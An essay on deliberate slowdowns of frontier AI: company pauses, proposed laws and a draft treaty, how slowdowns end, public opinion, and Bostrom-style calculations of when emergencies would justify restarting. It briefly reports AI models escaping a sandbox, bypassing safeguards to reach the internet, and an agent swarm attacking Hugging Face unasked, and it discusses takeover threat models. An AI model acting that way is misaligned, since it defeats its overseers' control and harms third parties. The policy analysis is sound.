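# Future needs that could end a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI

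## What a slowdown of frontier AI is and how one can end

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work to surpass them. A slowdown is a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI advances. A company can set the limit for itself, a legislature can write it into law, or states can agree on it by treaty. A pause is a slowdown with a limit of zero. During 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their own work, and two members of Congress introduced a bill that goes much further. A draft treaty for a halt that could last decades was already circulating.

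A lasting slowdown will eventually coincide with a problem that people believe faster AI would relieve, such as a pandemic, a war, a stagnant economy, the cost of an ageing population or an energy shortage. Whether that problem would justify ending the slowdown and whether it would actually end it are separate questions. Their answers can differ because governments sometimes drop good rules in a panic or keep bad ones out of habit.

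### How developers build frontier models, and why the speed worries people

A current AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, an automated process adjusts the weights until the model predicts a vast body of data well. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, and it gives the model its basic abilities. Further training then turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser.

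Compute is the computing power that all this takes. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and an estimated 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of the draft treaty its staff wrote. Training on that scale needs thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, so outsiders can see and limit compute more easily than ideas or code. Several proposals therefore rely on a compute cap, a limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model or do AI research.

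Models now do part of that research. They write code and help prepare training data, and each better model can help build the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. No model can yet build its successor without human help, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks one may be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The same article cites a November 2026 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

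People who want a slowdown fear that AI will become very powerful before anyone has learned to control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was alarmed by the speed-up from self-improvement and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly cause its extinction if its goals did not match human interests. The Hugging Face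 attack shows that agents can do serious things outside their task, but the predicted catastrophes are extrapolations about systems that do not exist yet.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI slowed down in response to specific events. In August 2026 it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running models that developers do not yet trust (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained access to the internet (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). At the end of that month it reportedly scrapped a planned release because its own researchers had raised safety concerns (discussed in Moveable Feed, *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question*, 2026).

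Anthropic says that no incident prompted its measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) presented them as first steps towards a law he wants for the whole industry. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety and security work has not gone far enough by then. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors. And it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

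Holding back a release is different from holding back training, because a company may keep using an unreleased model internally, including for research on the next one, so the frontier can advance out of public view. When Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's first essay, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Even the delay of pretraining is partial. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes, although dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security and more than 100 other employees are following them.

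Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile reply, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The delay does seem real, but outsiders have only the company's word for its length and purpose. Amodei's remedy is to have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Both companies have promised to admit them, but a long reply to the second essay, published in the newsletter thezvi, says that neither has yet given them full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

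### Proposed laws and a proposed treaty

Amodei would put five requirements into American law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make the technology safely. Only the first of these arguments concerns rivals, and the reply in thezvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's essay does not settle this, so it is hard to say how much of his opposition would remain under a working treaty.

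Other critics doubt Anthropic more than its essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but noted that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported his remarks together with a rival bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. That bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress puts comprehensive federal regulation in place.

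Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published the company's own, less detailed proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and they want developers to show sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* adds that the thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores. The article also notes that the proposal names no body to enforce the limits.

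States have discussed AI but have so far not agreed to limit the pace of its development. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the summit Xi Jinping called for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions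 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. Both governments had reacted coldly to Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

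The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what a binding limit between states might look like. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce this, states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (roughly $500,000 worth of hardware) into monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips, because efficiency gains would weaken the cap by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute. Existing AI applications could continue.

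The draft calls for a worldwide agreement. It estimates that an American pause alone would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pause without global enforcement would give perhaps a couple of years. The draft aims to postpone superintelligence for as long as it takes to solve the safety problem, "potentially decades", and acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

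### How much time the limits would buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of the company measures using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Those figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. The six-week delay of pretraining would add a delay of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland suspects is slightly too low.

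A simple calculation, far cruder than that model, shows why a wait costs so little. Research does not stop during a waiting period; the researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose that the old model lets a company work at twice its unaided speed and the new one at two and a half times. In a wait of 60 days the company then gets through 120 days' worth of unaided work, where the new model would have allowed 150. It can make up the missing 30 in 12 days once the wait is over. In general, if the old model multiplies research speed by *s*₀ and the new one by *s*₁, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by

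*W* × (1 − *s*₀/*s*₁) days.

That is always less than *W*, and it is large only when the new model is much better than the old one. The months in Lifland's figures come from many such setbacks in a row.

His medians summarise wide distributions, and they depend on AI speeding up research a great deal. If the speedup is small, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are close together, a waiting period slows progress very little, and six weeks without pretraining could well be the stronger measure. The figures also leave out Amodei's safety thresholds, which could in principle stop a company for much longer than 90 days. Lifland's colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield expect little from thresholds because nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, and they fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on compute for AI research,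 and ideally a pause while the United States negotiates with China.

Most of the measures provide less time than the parties say they need. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years. Lifland's own group estimates that a waiting period would yield months. Only the treaty is designed to last decades.

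These lengths also affect how much pressure an emergency could put on a government to end a slowdown. A law requiring waiting periods might last a generation, but suspending it would bring the next model forward by only weeks, so a government in an emergency would gain little. During a twenty-year halt, the gap between permitted AI and the AI that developers could have built would probably grow, and so would the temptation to end the halt. More emergencies would also occur during a long halt. If disasters of a given size strike at random, once in 25 years on average, the chance of at least one is below 1 percent in any two months but about 55 percent over twenty years.

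### Four ways a slowdown can end

Supporters of a slowdown hope it will end because someone has dealt with the risk and the limit is no longer needed. A careful drafter states in advance what would count as dealing with it, and this relaxation condition can be easy or hard to check. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would end when federal regulation is in place, which anyone could verify, though a new statute does not prove that the danger has passed. OpenAI's limits would loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Anthropic's delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied. When the company that gains from restarting also judges whether the condition is met, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it restarted because the risk was dealt with or because it was impatient.

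Every other ending is an unwinding, in which the slowdown is loosened or ended before it has met its purpose. The simplest kind is withdrawal. Treaties usually let a state leave after giving notice (12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues), while a company that has bound only itself can simply change its mind. Withdrawal from a treaty is at least public and dated, so the other parties know when it will happen and can respond, even if only by leaving too.

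A slowdown can also end when exemptions widen until the limit no longer restricts anything. An exemption permits a named use while the general limit stays in force. Anthropic's waiting period, for example, has from the start allowed work on alignment, safety and security to use a new model immediately. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as work on capabilities. The distinction is blurred in any case, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Each exemption may have a good reason behind it, and the restricted activity can resume without anyone deciding to end the slowdown or repeal the rule.

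A slowdown can also end because compliance lapses quietly. Developers stop keeping to the limit, or inspectors stop checking, even though the text hasn't changed and no one has claimed an exemption. Outsiders might notice little. At the start of December, for example, Webtekno wrote that it was still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause had ended. An emergency could end a slowdown in any of these ways, but a government that withdraws from a treaty has to defend its decision in public, while a quiet lapse can happen just because inspectors have something more urgent to do.

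## The argument from need and three tests for it

A government that ends a slowdown in an emergency will usually justify the decision by saying that people are suffering from something that faster AI would relieve. The argument has six premises when written out in full.

1. A grave harm is present or near.
2. AI beyond the limit would reduce the harm.
3. Existing models, or specialised models built for one kind of task, would not do as well.
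4. The help would come in time.
5. The gain outweighs the risk that the slowdown guards against.
6. The people who can lift the limit believe all this.

### Objections and replies

Some grave harm is always present, so premise 1 is suspiciously easy to satisfy. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, as Tristan Harris notes in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. But whoever set the limit already knew about cancer, so cancer can hardly count later as a new reason to lift the limit. The reply is that people can misjudge a familiar harm, and that they cannot have weighed a new pandemic or an old burden that has since doubled. A longer delay also does more harm. A six-week delay in AI might postpone a cure by six weeks, while a twenty-year halt might postpone it by twenty years.

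Critics of premise 2 say that a lack of intelligence may not be what holds up a solution. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist who carries a mutation that raises her own cancer risk, made this case in The Atlantic. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she thinks AI will help, but that clinical trials, finite biological data and ethical limits on experiments constrain progress. Commenters on the essay *The costs of caution* debated the same point. One expected diminishing returns if AI turned tens of thousands of biomedical researchers into hundreds of millions, but still predicted "a massive boost". Pierson's objection weakens promises of a cure more than it weakens premise 2, which requires only that AI reduce the harm.

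Premise 3 is probably where most arguments from need are weakest. Permitted AI would help too, so only the extra help from newer models counts in favour of a restart. One commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* guessed that economic growth would still climb comfortably above 5 percent a year if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because people would keep adapting it to uses such as robotics. A defender of premise 3 can answer that a specialised model works only if somebody has built it for the problem and has the data to train it, and that in a new kind of emergency there may be neither a model nor data.

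The help may also come too late. The commenter who predicted a boost to medicine pointed out that scientists designed the Covid vaccine very quickly, and that trials, manufacture and distribution took most of the time. Frontier models also take months to train. The strength of this objection depends on the limit. A company holding back a finished model can release it within days, but a country that had banned large training runs for ten years would first have to reassemble the teams and perhaps the chips. A long halt therefore makes premise 3 more plausible and premise 4 less so. If chips keep improving during the halt, however, developers could catch up in one jump, which Scott Alexander discusses as "compute overhang" in *Pause For Thought*, his account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. The help would then arrive sooner, but people would have less chance to find and fix faults than with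 gradual progress, so premise 5 would be harder to defend.

Premise 5 faces an objection based on the size of the stakes. According to the astronomical waste argument, set out in *The standard case for delaying AI*, an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth far more than faster technology. If that is right, almost no emergency could justify a restart that added to the risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument* replies that AI systems which replaced humanity could still spread intelligence through the universe. The catastrophe would then fall on the eight billion people now alive, the same people a pandemic or a war threatens. The two risks can then be compared, but eight billion lives are still a great deal to weigh against any emergency. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, disputes that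 self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If it is right, there was little reason for a slowdown in the first place. Either way, the need has to outweigh only the risk that the restart adds, since some of the danger from AI would remain with the limit in place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled a trade-off of this kind.

As for premise 6, a leader can end a slowdown without believing any of the argument. A company may want revenue, or a president may want to beat a rival, and either can use an emergency as an excuse. But the excuse is useful only if legislators, voters or allied governments believe it.

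### Why a good argument and an effective one can differ

The first five premises are about the harm, the technology and the risk. Together they would justify a restart even if nobody in power had thought of them. But only premise 6 can cause a restart, because people act on what they believe.

A false belief can therefore end a slowdown. Suppose that during a pandemic a cabinet becomes convinced that a frontier model would deliver a vaccine within weeks, when the delay actually comes from the trials. The cabinet lifts the limit even though premise 4 is false and the restart is unjustified.

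People can also fail to act on a sound argument. In the 2023 debate Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might drag on, citing supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Alexander adds that the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines so slowly that hundreds of thousands of people die from unnecessary delays. He gives no source for that number, but if it is even roughly right, a large, continuing harm has not been enough to loosen the rules.

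Nora Belrose, who also opposed a pause, feared nearly the opposite of what Barnett did. She expected political pressure to build for an end to the pause as soon as other countries began to catch up, and thought the decision would turn into a culture war almost unrelated to the state of safety research. Each could be right about a different slowdown, and either prediction could come true whether or not ending the pause was wise.

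### Credible, shared and lasting needs

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together give a test of whether a need is credible. A need passes if frontier AI beyond the limit would relieve it in time and nothing already permitted would work as well. Whether it passes is a question of fact, so a need that fails the test cannot justify a restart, however many people feel it.

The test from Premise 6 is whether the need is shared, meaning that the people who can lift the limit, at home and abroad, feel the need at the same time. Who those people are depends on the limit. A few executives may be able to end a company's own pause, while changing a federal law normally takes Congress and the president. One state can withdraw from a treaty alone, but an agreed restart requires the other states to feel the need too. If only one country is suffering, its rivals may suspect that it is trying to gain a lead.

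A need is lasting if it persists through both the decision to restart and the work that follows. This test comes from premises 4 and 6, which both involve time. Help that takes a year is no use against a shortage that ends in three months, and by then the politicians who were ready to act may have lost interest. A lasting need is therefore both a better justification for restarting and a more likely cause of it. Premise 5 has no test here because it depends as much on the danger of AI as on the need.

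### How the length of a slowdown changes the needs that matter

If a sudden emergency has the same chance *p* of striking each year, and the years are independent, the chance of escaping it for *T* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance that it strikes at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

An event with a 2 percent chance of happening each year has about a 4 percent chance of happening during a two-year slowdown and a 33 percent chance during a twenty-year one.

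| Yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% |

Someone drafting a short pause can largely ignore rare disasters and focus on pressures that already exist, but a pause meant to last decades has to account for both, especially since there are several kinds of disaster. If five unrelated kinds each have a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, the chance of at least one is 18 percent over two years and 87 percent over twenty.

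Not every emergency would end a slowdown. If only one in four emergencies with a 2 percent yearly chance did so, the yearly chance of an emergency ending the slowdown would be 0.5 percent, and the chance over twenty years would fall from 33 to about 10 percent. The formula also assumes that disasters do not cause one another, but a war can easily cause an energy shortage.

Slow needs do not fit the formula. The population is already ageing, for example, but the burden may or may not become intolerable before the slowdown ends. That depends on how long the slowdown lasts, as Alexander's estimate illustrates. Without AI, he puts the chance that civilisation ends or goes into severe decline within 100 years at more than 50 percent, with engineered pathogens the most likely cause. Spread evenly over the century, a 50 percent chance comes to 1.4 percent in two years and 13 percent in twenty. He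 expects social and economic decline to take a few generations to reach crisis level, so it should account for less of the early risk than an even spread implies. His figure is a personal guess, but it explains how he can favour short, carefully designed pauses while fearing a permanent one.

### What the public would give up for slower AI

Voters cannot lift a limit themselves, but in a democracy they influence the people who can. Many polls about the pace of AI mention no drawbacks to slowing it. In September 2026, 64 percent of 2,140 American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). A year earlier, 67 percent of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16 percent opposed it (full wording in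 Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*).

Majorities also favor caution in the few surveys that mention its drawbacks. The poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) asked Americans whether companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or develop it quickly and accept some mistakes. Seventy-seven percent chose the slow approach and 23 percent the fast one. Support for going slowly ranged from 63 percent among millennials to 91 percent among baby boomers. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a nationally representative Gallup survey that offered adults a similar choice. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development even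 if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Gallup did the interviews in April and May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026).

Polls find similar results when caution could mean losing ground to China. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead.

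In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred. Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those aimed at innovation. The preference was weaker among people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs, and in China it was not statistically significant. Both exceptions matter for a treaty, because most officials come from that educated, high-income professional group and no treaty would work without China.

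Respondents to these questions were not told how many lives or how much income would be lost to a delay. The "breakthroughs" in the Axios question could mean a cancer drug or a better phone. The benefits people already expect from AI hint at which needs would persuade them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, in early 2026, 57 percent of 1,330 American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years and 16 percent a negative one. For the economy, 19 percent expected a positive effect and 38 percent a negative one. A government that wanted to restart AI for the sake of medicine would therefore begin with much more public support than one that wanted growth. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) also found that optimism about AI's effect on the economy had declined since 2025.

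These majorities are not reliable forecasts of opinion in an emergency, because respondents gave up nothing by choosing caution and their choice depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but only 21 percent chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. An emergency would give people an alternative that no survey had offered them, such as a promised vaccine.

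Opinion on AI may also be shallow. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Opinion can change quickly too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, and opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. Lundgren and Tallberg expect views on AI regulation to follow perceived risks and prominent events, as views on nuclear power have. A pandemic could make delay look intolerable, but a disaster caused by AI would probably make people more willing to accept it.

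Even stable majority support for caution might not protect a limit on AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear of giving China an advantage, though 67 percent of adults disapprove of his performance on AI.

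## How large an emergency would have to be to outweigh the risk

Premise 5 requires the gain from a restart to outweigh the risk it adds. Whether it does depends on what counts as the gain. A restart during a pandemic might save some of the people the virus would otherwise kill, but someone who counts only those lives can justify very little risk. The restart might also bring forward cures for heart disease, cancer and ageing, which kill far more people than most pandemics do. Someone who counts those cures as well can justify an enormous risk, with or without an emergency.

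### Bostrom's two life expectancies

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the cures that superintelligence could bring as a reason to launch it. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so the world without superintelligence is not safe either. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The surgery might kill the patient but can still raise life expectancy. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective.

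His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in the two cases. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant at *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. People can therefore expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with one. Launching gives them more when

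*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person another 40 years. He assumes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly mortality at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent. Someone whose risk stayed that low would live another 1,400 years on average. If the quality of life didn't change, launching would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

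In a more cautious case, a successful launch adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing itself proves incurable. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 66.7 percent in this case and 98.6 percent in the earlier one.

These percentages depend heavily on how people value distant years. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes each year of life count about 3 percent less than the year before. His formulas then imply a threshold of about 44 percent in the 1,400-year case, less than half the original figure. He also doubts that most people value a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year one, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Allowing for this makes launching somewhat less attractive but does not overturn his results.

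### Adding an emergency to the model

An emergency that kills people raises *m*₀. Bostrom does not work out how this changes the two thresholds, but we can calculate it from his formula. If mortality doubles permanently and a successful launch would end the emergency, life expectancy without a launch falls from 40 years to 20, and the cautious threshold doubles. If mortality doubles for only two years, life expectancy falls to about 38.1 years and the thresholds hardly change.

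| Mortality without a launch | Threshold if success brings 1,400 years | Threshold if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Doubled for two years | 97.3% | 36.5% |
| Doubled for good | 98.6% | 66.7% |

Even a temporary doubling of *m*₀ is a very large emergency in this model. At a constant mortality of 1 in 40, about 205 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would die each year, so doubling *m*₀ adds about 205 million deaths a year. Actual deaths are about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day, because real people's risk is low when they are young and rises with age. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times) for 2020 and 2021 together. A pandemic of that size would shorten the average remaining life by only about 26 days and raise the cautious threshold from 33.33 to 33.45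 percent.

On Bostrom's assumptions, the case for launching was nearly as strong before the pandemic as during it. People who think the risk is above the threshold in normal times will almost certainly still think so in an emergency. A disaster would have to last for decades, or be many times deadlier than Covid, to change the conclusion for more than the small group whose risk estimates fall just above the normal threshold.

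### Launching later instead of never

The choice between now and never leaves out what most supporters of a slowdown want, which is to launch later and more safely. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long it is best to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, but some people die who would have lived to benefit. Without discounting, it is best to keep waiting as long as the current risk is higher than

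(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this limit is about 19 percent and the best wait is 9.4 years. Putting a permanently doubled *m*₀ into the same formula raises the limit to about 32 percent and cuts the wait to 4.3 years. Adding a permanent death toll at the yearly rate of 2020 and 2021 cuts it by only three or four months.

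A more detailed version allows for safety research that may go faster once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system already exists when the pause begins. The risk falls at 70 percent a year for about the first four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. This version also includes the 3 percent discount rate, a mild aversion to risk, and a life after the launch that is twice as good as life before it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best pause lengths for this scenario, both with normal mortality and with mortality that is doubled from the start of the pause until the launch.

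| Risk when the pause begins | Best pause, normal mortality | Best pause, doubled mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 5.6 years |

Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest and adds that a larger rise in mortality would have a larger effect. "Modest" fits most of the table, but not a cut from 6.3 years to 2.6. The effect is uneven because safety progress in the model slows abruptly after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, so the best pause often ends at one of those points. Higher mortality may not change the best pause until a whole period of slow progress is no longer worth waiting for, and then the pause shortens sharply. Real safety research is unlikely to slow at such fixed points, so the exact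 pause lengths mean little.

For a shorter slowdown, the actual death rate is a better guide to scale. About 124 million people, or 1.5 percent of the population, die in two years. If each of them would otherwise have lived the 1,400 years, a two-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by roughly 1.5 percentage points. A pandemic like that of 2020 and 2021 would raise this threshold by at most 0.18 points, and only if the launch prevented every excess death. Even at the height of such an emergency, ordinary deaths would account for most of the loss from delay.

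The argument can also support a longer slowdown, because fewer people would die during the wait if ordinary medicine or specialised AI reduced mortality. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. A government under pressure to restart could therefore reduce some of that pressure by spending more on medicine that the limit already allows.

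### Counting only the relief

A minister who proposes a restart during a pandemic would probably argue that newer AI will help with the pandemic. Suppose that the restart would avert a tenth of 14.9 million excess deaths, or about 1.5 million. The tenth is only an illustration, since how much AI could speed up a vaccine or drug depends on much besides research. If every life counts equally, an extinction risk of *x* would mean 8.2 billion × *x* deaths on average. The restart would therefore cause more deaths than it averted, on average, if it added an extinction risk of more than about 0.018 percent, or 1 in 5,500.

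Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the break-even risk further, because pandemics often kill people who are already old or ill. If the people saved would live another 10 years on average, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even risk drops to about 0.0045 percent.

Reversing the same calculation gives how large an emergency would have to be to justify a given risk. If a restart would avert a share *f* of the emergency's deaths in a world of *N* people, justifying an added risk of *x* requires an emergency that would otherwise kill at least *x* × *N*/*f* people.

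| Added risk of extinction | Lives the restart must save | Deaths in the emergency, if the restart averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 82,000 | 820,000 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 8.2 million |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 82 million |
| 1% | 82 million | 820 million |
| 10% | 820 million | 8.2 billion |

People who disagree about AI risk will therefore disagree about which emergencies are large enough. Someone who believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and that a restart would add a hundredth of that, accepts an added risk of 0.1 percent. The emergency would have to kill 82 million people, more than five times the excess deaths of 2020 and 2021. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1 percent, and attributes a tenth of it to the restart, would need an emergency that killed 8.2 million, and the Covid pandemic would have qualified. No one can measure the added risk this precisely,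 so an official who wants to restart can almost always pick an estimate low enough to justify it.

The 97 percent and 0.018 percent figures come from the same formula. If people have an average of 40 years left to live and their quality of life doesn't change, a launch that adds *g* years to that average is worth a risk of up to *g*/(40 + *g*). In the long-life case, *g* is 1,360 years, which gives the 97 percent. In the cautious case, it is 20 years. A gain of one year would justify a risk of about 2.4 percent. Saving 1.5 million lives in a pandemic adds less than three days to the average life across everyone alive, which gives the 0.018 percent. Bostrom's percentages are so high because he counts the benefit of ending most ordinary deaths, which would occur with or without an emergency.

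The two calculations are therefore easy to confuse in a political debate. A government could restart development because of a pandemic but justify the decision with the prospect of cures for old age. It already knew about old age and cancer when it agreed to the slowdown, so the emergency adds a reason to restart only as large as the relief AI would bring, unless it also changes what people believe about the cures or the risk.

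### Objections to the person-affecting sum

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to nearly everything that Bostrom leaves out. He is dismayed that a philosopher known for stressing the value of future generations counts only people now alive. Bostrom says he has left the wider question for later work, but misaligned superintelligence might arrive before that work does, and Häggström sees the deferral as a way to publish a reckless conclusion and disown it when challenged.

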